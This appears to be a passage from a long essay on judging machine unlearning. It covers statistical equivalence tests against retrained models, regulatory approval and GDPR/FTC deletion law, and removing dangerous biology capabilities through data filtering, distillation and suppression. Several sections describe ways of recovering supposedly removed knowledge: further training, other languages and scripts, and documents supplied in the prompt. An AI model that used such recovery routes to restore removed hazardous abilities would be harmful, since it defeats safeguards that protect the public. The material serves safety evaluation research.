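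5. Calculate the number of seeds. In the three-method example, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a margin of 1.2, a method that matched retraining perfectly would need 13 original and 13 retrained models for an 80% chance of passing. A noisy measure needs more.

6. Test both sides. Apply TOST to every measure, and approve the method only if it passes them all. Put the original model through the same tests, and confirm that it fails.

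7. Test retained performance. Use a non-inferiority test against the retrained models on the retain set, on new data, and separately on data that resemble the forget set.

8. Report everything. Publish the intervals, the results for each request, the failed attempts and any changes to the plan.

The choice of measures in step 3 can decide the outcome. Khan and colleagues counted 170 models as healthy because they kept at least 70% retain accuracy. Of these, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in forget and retain accuracy, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations. An evaluator who could choose between these measures after seeing the results could report either success or failure.

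The number of seeds needed in step 5 can also depend on the measure. Habbati and colleagues tested how well forgotten CIFAR-100 classes could be recovered from a few examples. The results varied so much between classes that they would have needed about 40 classes for a clear result, but they had ten. A linear probe was less noisy and gave a clear result with the same ten classes.

Testing the original model in step 6 serves the same purpose as a placebo group in a drug trial. In the materials paper, models predicted the energy of crystals. The unchanged original's squared error on a removed record was typically 0.93 times that of the retrained model, well inside the 80% to 125% range used for generic drugs. Three unlearning methods, including finetuning on the retain set, had almost the same ratio, so an evaluator using that range could have approved them all without learning whether they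 did anything. Gradient ascent raised the error on removed records to three times the retrained level and the error on new data by 8%, so it would fail steps 6 and 7.

### Who pays, and approving a method once

Generic manufacturers pay for their own trials, and developers who profit from a faster unlearning method could likewise pay for its evaluation. A regulator or independent laboratory should choose the forget sets and check the results. Testing every request this way would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid, so a regulator could approve a method once for a defined range of uses. The approval would specify the type of network and data, the largest permitted request and the number of successive deletions allowed. The developer would test a sample of requests from that range, including difficult ones. Approving the method fits the argument by Thudi and colleagues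 that unlearning is a property of the algorithm and not of a single model.

Testing 20 requests with 13 seeds would take the equivalent of about 325 training runs. The applicant would train 13 original models and 260 retrained ones, then run the unlearning method 260 times. If each run of the method takes 20% as much computation as retraining, roughly the maximum that Triantafillou and colleagues allowed in the competition, those runs add the equivalent of 52 more. Each later request saves 0.8 of a training run, so the method would have to handle about 406 requests to save as much computation as the evaluation used. For a provider that would otherwise retrain once a month, handling all requests together, that would take 34 years.

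Approval is therefore attractive mainly if many developers can share it or if requests must be handled quickly. Sharing assumes that a method works on other models and data, but some of the competition's leading entries didn't. The FDA's approval of the antidepressant Budeprion XL at an untested dose is also a warning against assuming that results carry over. For large language models, even 13 full pretraining runs are infeasible, so the standard is practical only for data from later, shorter training stages.

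After approval, a developer could run a simpler check on each deletion request, such as whether forget accuracy is within the range seen during the evaluation. Every few months, an auditor could compare the current model with one retrained on all the remaining data. Without that comparison, small errors from successive deletions could add up, just as small losses in effectiveness can when each new antibiotic is compared only with the one before.

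### How a developer could game the standard

The easiest way for a developer to game the standard is to choose favourable requests. Records with near-duplicates in the retain set barely change the model when removed, so almost any method passes on them. An independent evaluator should therefore choose the forget sets. If the margin is a fraction of the gap, a developer could also train the original model for too long. The model would then memorise more, which would widen the gap and so increase the allowed difference. Requiring the developer to train the original model with the same recipe as the deployed model would limit this.

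A developer could also repeat the evaluation until a bad method passed by chance, so the standard should require developers to register each attempt in advance.

Developers can also game measures they know in advance, as Yang and Yeung showed by cheating their own query-based tests. Keeping one measure and some of the test questions secret would make this riskier, but it conflicts with publishing the full plan. The evaluator can resolve the conflict by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret parts at the start and revealing them afterwards.

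Finally, a developer could get a good method approved and then not use it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes compliance as a game between an AI operator and an auditor. The operator weighs the accuracy it would lose by unlearning against the penalty it faces if an audit detects a violation. Suppose a violation saves the operator 1 million euros and the fine is 10 million. If audits catch one violation in twenty, the expected fine is 500,000 euros, half of what the operator saves. A stricter margin doesn't help if auditors rarely check whether the developer ran the method.

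### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data on certain grounds, including unlawful processing and the withdrawal of consent. The article doesn't mention trained models or how closely an unlearned model must match a retrained one. It clearly covers a stored photograph, but whether it covers a model's weights depends on whether they still contain personal data.

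The EDPB says regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can access. Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks that were tried.

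This differs from retrain equivalence, because an unlearned model could behave quite unlike a retrained one and still reveal nothing about anybody. However, the EDPB includes membership inference among the attacks to test for, so over-forgetting that exposes a deleted record could count against a developer. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that the law requires less than removing the data's influence, because anonymising personal data already satisfies the right to be forgotten. The EDPB agrees that the GDPR doesn't apply to the operation of a truly anonymous model, but its secretariat calls the bar for anonymity high in a presentation (EDPB, 2025).

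If a developer used data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. They must consider proportionality and may take into account whether the developer can fix the problem by retraining. The opinion mentions unlearning only briefly, among voluntary measures that can reduce the effect on people. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the opinion, notes that erasure may be technically complex for such models.

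US regulators have avoided the question of closeness by requiring companies to delete entire models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data illegally. In 2021, the photo company Everalbum had 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected user data. An unlearned model could not satisfy such an order, no matter how closely it matched a retrained one.

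*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), a law article, argues that the remedy often fails to meet its own principles because many companies share control of an AI system and data pass between them in complicated ways.

In April 2026, the facial-recognition company Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos of OkCupid users and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had settled with OkCupid in March over the site's transfer of the photos in 2014. The settlement carried no financial penalty, and Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). On the day the FTC released the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but that all options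 remained open. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* takes this as a sign that the FTC may use these measures less.

No authority appears to have set a numerical tolerance for unlearning. The EDPB's opinion comes closest with the word "insignificant", but it doesn't define the word numerically. If US regulators stop ordering the deletion of whole models, they will also have to decide how much of the data's influence may remain.

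## Removing dangerous capabilities

The standard for removing data penalises a model that forgets more than a retrained one, because too much forgetting can expose the person whose record the developer deleted. If a developer instead wants a language model that can't help anyone build a biological weapon, nobody is entitled to a model that keeps some of that knowledge, and it is less obvious why the result should match a model that never saw the material.

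Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, separate the two tasks by what the forget set represents. When the target is a capability, the forget set contains hand-picked examples of what the model shouldn't be able to do, and the retain set contains hand-picked examples of what it should. Neither set has to come from the training data, so retraining on the retain set would make no sense. The usual reference is a *filtered model*, which a developer trains from scratch after removing material on the dangerous subject from the training data.

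### What filtering achieves

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. A keyword list flagged 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% in a smaller collection used at the end of training. Their stricter filter removed all of these. A weaker filter sent the flagged documents in the smaller collection to a small classifier, which restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

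They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of biology facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model can get 46% right by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

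O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous text. Circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so an evaluator who stopped there would have preferred it. But filtering held up better when the models were trained further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what methods applied after training could withstand. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

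Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They filtered out whole documents for some models and only the medical words and phrases for others. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest word-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. Matching the document-filtered model would take about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The word-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in other subjects.

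The main argument for using a model trained on filtered data as the reference is that it shows how little a model can know about a subject while remaining good at everything else, and how much effort it then takes to teach the subject back.

### Matching the answers of a filtered model

An unlearned model can give the same answers as a model trained on filtered data and still be much less safe. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the second's predictions in both languages until almost no difference remained, so by any test of outputs it had unlearned Korean nearly perfectly. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text, the imitating model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. They found the same pattern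 when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

The cause was the imitator's initial weights. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same filtered model relearned Korean about as slowly as the filtered model itself. The earlier proof showed that two models can agree on every output and still differ internally, but it relied on a specially constructed model. Here, ordinary training produced a very similar result.

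Lee and colleagues turned this finding into a method. They suppressed the unwanted skill with a standard unlearning method and then trained a fresh network to imitate the result. The fresh network relearned far more slowly than the suppressed one, in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model. A less expensive version doesn't start from scratch but mixes random noise into the suppressed model's weights before the imitation stage:

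new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β scales the noise. At the strongest settings, this matched the filtered model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while a filter has to judge all of it. On a 2-billion-parameter model and the weapons benchmark the results were less impressive. Resistance improved, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%, perhaps because the imitation stage was very short compared with the original training.

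### Measuring how fast an ability returns

Slow relearning is good evidence of removal only when the model is compared with one that never had the ability. Any capable model can learn a new subject, and one trained on biology will learn medicine faster than one with no relevant training. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) made this comparison for image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class. They adjusted only the last layer, using artificial feature vectors instead of real images, and scored how much of the class they recovered and how much accuracy remained on the other classes. They then subtracted the score of a model retrained without the class. Several unlearning methods left the class easy to recover, but only some of them left it easier to recover than in the retrained model. For the others, as with linear probes, features learned from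 the remaining classes can explain the recovery.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* instead treats slow relearning as a goal. Its measure adds up the model's excess error on the forget set throughout relearning, so it depends on both how fast the model recovers and how badly it performs at the start. Suppose the excess error falls exponentially, from a at the start to a · e^(−rt) after t steps. The total is then a/r. A model with a = 10 and r = 1 scores 10, and a model with a = 2 and r = 0.25 scores 8. The first model scores higher even though it recovers sooner, with its excess error falling to 0.1 in about 5 steps, compared with 12 for the second.

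A damaged model can also score well. In the paper's experiments, SalUn had a high delay, but when the request covered a random 30% of the images, its accuracy on the retain set was 57%, compared with 93% after retraining. When the task was to unlearn nudity in an image generator, a modified version of SalUn halved the share of nude pictures but had a slightly lower delay than the standard version.

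It is better to fix a level of performance and count the training needed to reach it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) count how many tokens of medical text a model must train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They train each model with the settings that get it there fastest, then divide its token count by the filtered model's.

Even this ratio depends on the filter. Rathi and Radford tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing word-level filtering took 13 times as many. The tokens needed to undo filtering therefore differed almost ninefold between two models made from the same collection of text, so an evaluator has to specify the filter as carefully as the training recipe.

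### What a filtered model may still know

Filtering removes documents, but a model may learn the same knowledge from the documents that remain. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) raises this as a general objection to treating retraining as the gold standard. A developer can leave out a particular scientific paper on designing viruses, but can't identify the set of documents that teach a model how to make something toxic, because the model may combine what it learned from many harmless ones. The paper's clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw the character, which appeared in the data only in people's own photographs.

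They also doubt that anyone can draw the boundary of such a filter without being arbitrary. A developer trying to remove Spiderman might delete the official images but miss photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove Spiderman, but also far too much unrelated material.

Language models can pick up a subject from very little text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Their own filter disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of words. Filtering has so far worked better on larger models, but they warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, so the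 experiments can't show whether the trend would reverse.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking mostly didn't, whether or not they were also filtered. No combination of defenses worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

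The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. They cite earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. For such behaviours, a filtered model would be a poor reference even if a developer could match it exactly.

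O'Brien and colleagues reasonably answer the point about supplied documents by noting that someone who can find the right document can read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the reader only needs a fact stated on the page, but less so when the document is difficult and the model can explain it, correct the reader's mistakes or connect it with other documents.

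The objection from harmless documents also works in the other direction. If a filtered model can work something out from ordinary biology, then a model that can't has probably lost some ordinary biology. On this view, removing more of the danger than filtering does means removing useful knowledge too. This is an empirical question, and Glarou and Jaggi published relevant results in November 2026.

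### Going beyond the filtered model

Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbour to keep. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and trained models with up to about a billion parameters on the remaining text. For some models, they also used the removed text, taking one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps.

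The table gives results for the largest models. Each loss is the increase over an unfiltered model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, so a higher number means less knowledge. The last column shows how much medical text it took for each model to match the unfiltered model on such text.

| Model | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Medical tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
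| Word-level filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training made the subject about 20 times slower to relearn than document filtering alone did, up from three times in the smallest models. Biology knowledge also declined, but only by 0.15 more than under filtering. A model can therefore retain much less of the target subject than the filtered model does without losing a comparable amount of related knowledge. For a developer concerned only with safety, requiring equivalence with the filtered model would rule out the best model in the table.

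A developer can't get this result simply by making the model worse. RMU raised the medical loss even more than suppression did, but its effect disappeared after a fourteenth as much training. In another experiment, Glarou and Jaggi had ordinary training and suppression share the running averages of past adjustments that the training software keeps. On a small model, the increase in medical loss went from 0.47 to 10.99, which a removal score would count as a large improvement, but relearning took no longer. The increase in biology loss went from 0.57 to 25.60.

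O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond filtering by adding documents that contained false information about the dangerous subject. This barely slowed relearning, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' benchmark scores. They suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help the models guess the answers.

In absolute terms, all the medical models recovered quickly. Two million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest suppressed model had trained on, and the filtered model recovered after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. These figures are compatible with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the end points differ. A model may get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style long before it can answer questions about their content. The results do show that matching a filtered model doesn't guarantee safety once the weights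 are public. Glarou and Jaggi used a single pretraining run for each model, and don't claim that the trend continues in larger models or holds for hazardous subjects.

### Every route to the same knowledge

In October 2026, Lizzo and Heck argued against accepting forgetting on a single benchmark. They distinguish *behavioural forgetting*, in which a model appears to have forgotten when tested in one particular way, from *information inaccessibility*, in which nobody can recover the information by any of a stated set of means. They call these means access paths. Testing should proceed through three levels of difficulty:

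- the original questions
- the same questions in other words, languages, scripts or media
- deliberate attempts at recovery, including further training.

Their evidence concerns the second level. After unlearning TOFU's authors in English, their model still failed the test in Hindi script, and unlearning in Hindi didn't reliably carry over to the other languages. They attribute this to the model's weights, where the languages share much of the structure that stores a fact and each language adds a smaller part of its own. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while removing one language's own part mainly affected that language.

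The failures are sound evidence, but the passes rest only on TOFU's high p-values. Lizzo and Heck were writing about privacy. They studied the languages with one unlearning method and facts the models had learned only in later training.

The argument is, if anything, stronger for dangerous knowledge, because someone who wants it needs only one way to recover it and is motivated to look. But making knowledge inaccessible is also a different goal from matching a model trained on filtered data. A filter built on English keywords may leave the same facts in the training data in other languages, and the filtered model will then contain them. An unlearned model that matched the filtered model in every language would meet the closeness standard perfectly and still be unsafe. Lizzo and Heck accept that testing can never certify that information is inaccessible, so an evaluator has to list the ways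 of recovering it that matter and test each one.

### A one-sided test

When the goal is to remove dangerous capabilities, an evaluator can therefore drop the lower limit on forgetting and replace two-sided equivalence with three one-sided requirements. This combination is a proposal rather than an established procedure.

**A ceiling on the dangerous ability.** The null hypothesis is that the model's ability is at or above the ceiling, and the developer has to provide evidence that it is lower. Suppose a regulator accepts a score of up to 35% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25%. The reduced weapons benchmark has 868 questions, which puts the upper end of the one-sided 95% interval about 2.6 points above the observed score, so a model that scores 32% passes and one that scores 33% fails. The sample consists of questions rather than training runs because the test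 is about the one model the developer will release.

The maximum acceptable score on a benchmark of dangerous capabilities should be based on a judgement about harm. If it were based on the score of a model trained on filtered data, a filter that missed dangerous material could raise the limit enough for a dangerous model to pass. The unlearned model has to stay below the limit however it is accessed, including when the prompt contains relevant documents. The main weakness of this test is the benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues concede that theirs measures factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

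A very low score should also be investigated. A model that gets 5% right on a four-option test with shuffled options, where guessing would get about 25%, must have some information about the correct answers in order to avoid them. A criterion that only sets a maximum score would pass this model.

**A non-inferiority test on retained abilities** requires the model to be worse than the reference by no more than a set margin, separately for general knowledge and for the nearest harmless subject. In the table, with a margin of 0.2 relative to the filtered model, suppression would pass in biology, but word-level filtering and RMU would fail. Relative to the unfiltered model, all four would fail. An evaluator should report both comparisons. The filtered model is the fairer reference for judging an unlearning method, because it exposes damage that filtering would have avoided. Comparison with the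 unfiltered model shows the total loss to users, which matters for deciding whether to remove the subject at all.

**A minimum relearning time.** The model must take nearly as long as the filtered model to relearn the ability, or longer. Suppose the evaluator requires it to need at least 80% as many tokens as the filtered model and trains each model five times, with counts that vary by about 10% between runs. The lower end of the interval for the ratio is then about 0.89 times the observed ratio, so the model passes if its observed ratio is at least 0.90. Lee and colleagues' imitator would have passed any test of outputs but failed this requirement. Because some filtered models acquire the ability quickly, a regulator may also want an absolute minimum if the developer will publish the weights.

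Taken at face value, the results show that, of the table's alternatives to document filtering, only suppression during training meets the last two requirements with these margins. This is only a rough trial, because nobody fixed the margins before the experiment, one pretraining run per model can't show how much results vary between runs, and the ceiling can't be applied to medicine, which isn't dangerous.

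The test also requires a filtered model, which is hard to produce for the largest systems. A developer could train a filtered and an unfiltered model at a smaller size and apply the unlearning method to the unfiltered one, but resistance to relearning changes with size. Rathi and Radford found that RMU fell further behind filtering as their models got larger, so a method that passes in a small model might fail in a large one.

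### When too much forgetting still matters

The privacy risk of over-forgetting mostly disappears for dangerous subjects, because a model that plainly knows nothing about biological weapons gives nobody away.

Fine detail could be an exception. If a model answers every question about a laboratory procedure except those on one step, a reader can infer from the gap which step the developer thought important. Removing a somewhat wider area would hide this but also remove more harmless knowledge.

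That loss of harmless knowledge is the main harm from over-forgetting here. Biology students, doctors and vaccine researchers use knowledge very close to what a developer wants to remove. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They also found that a filtered model regains much of what it lacks early in further training. Offering two models in this way works only for companies that keep their weights private.

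How a model fails also matters. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave bad medical answers instead of saying that they knew nothing about medicine. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria, and another told a user with dry lips that the cause could be cancer or heart disease. An unlearned model that matched these answers would be closer to the reference than one that declined to answer, but worse for anyone who relied on it.

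A developer can train a filtered model to refuse. After this training, the model with word-level filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. They also found that filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so filtering would not suit a developer who wanted a model to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology.
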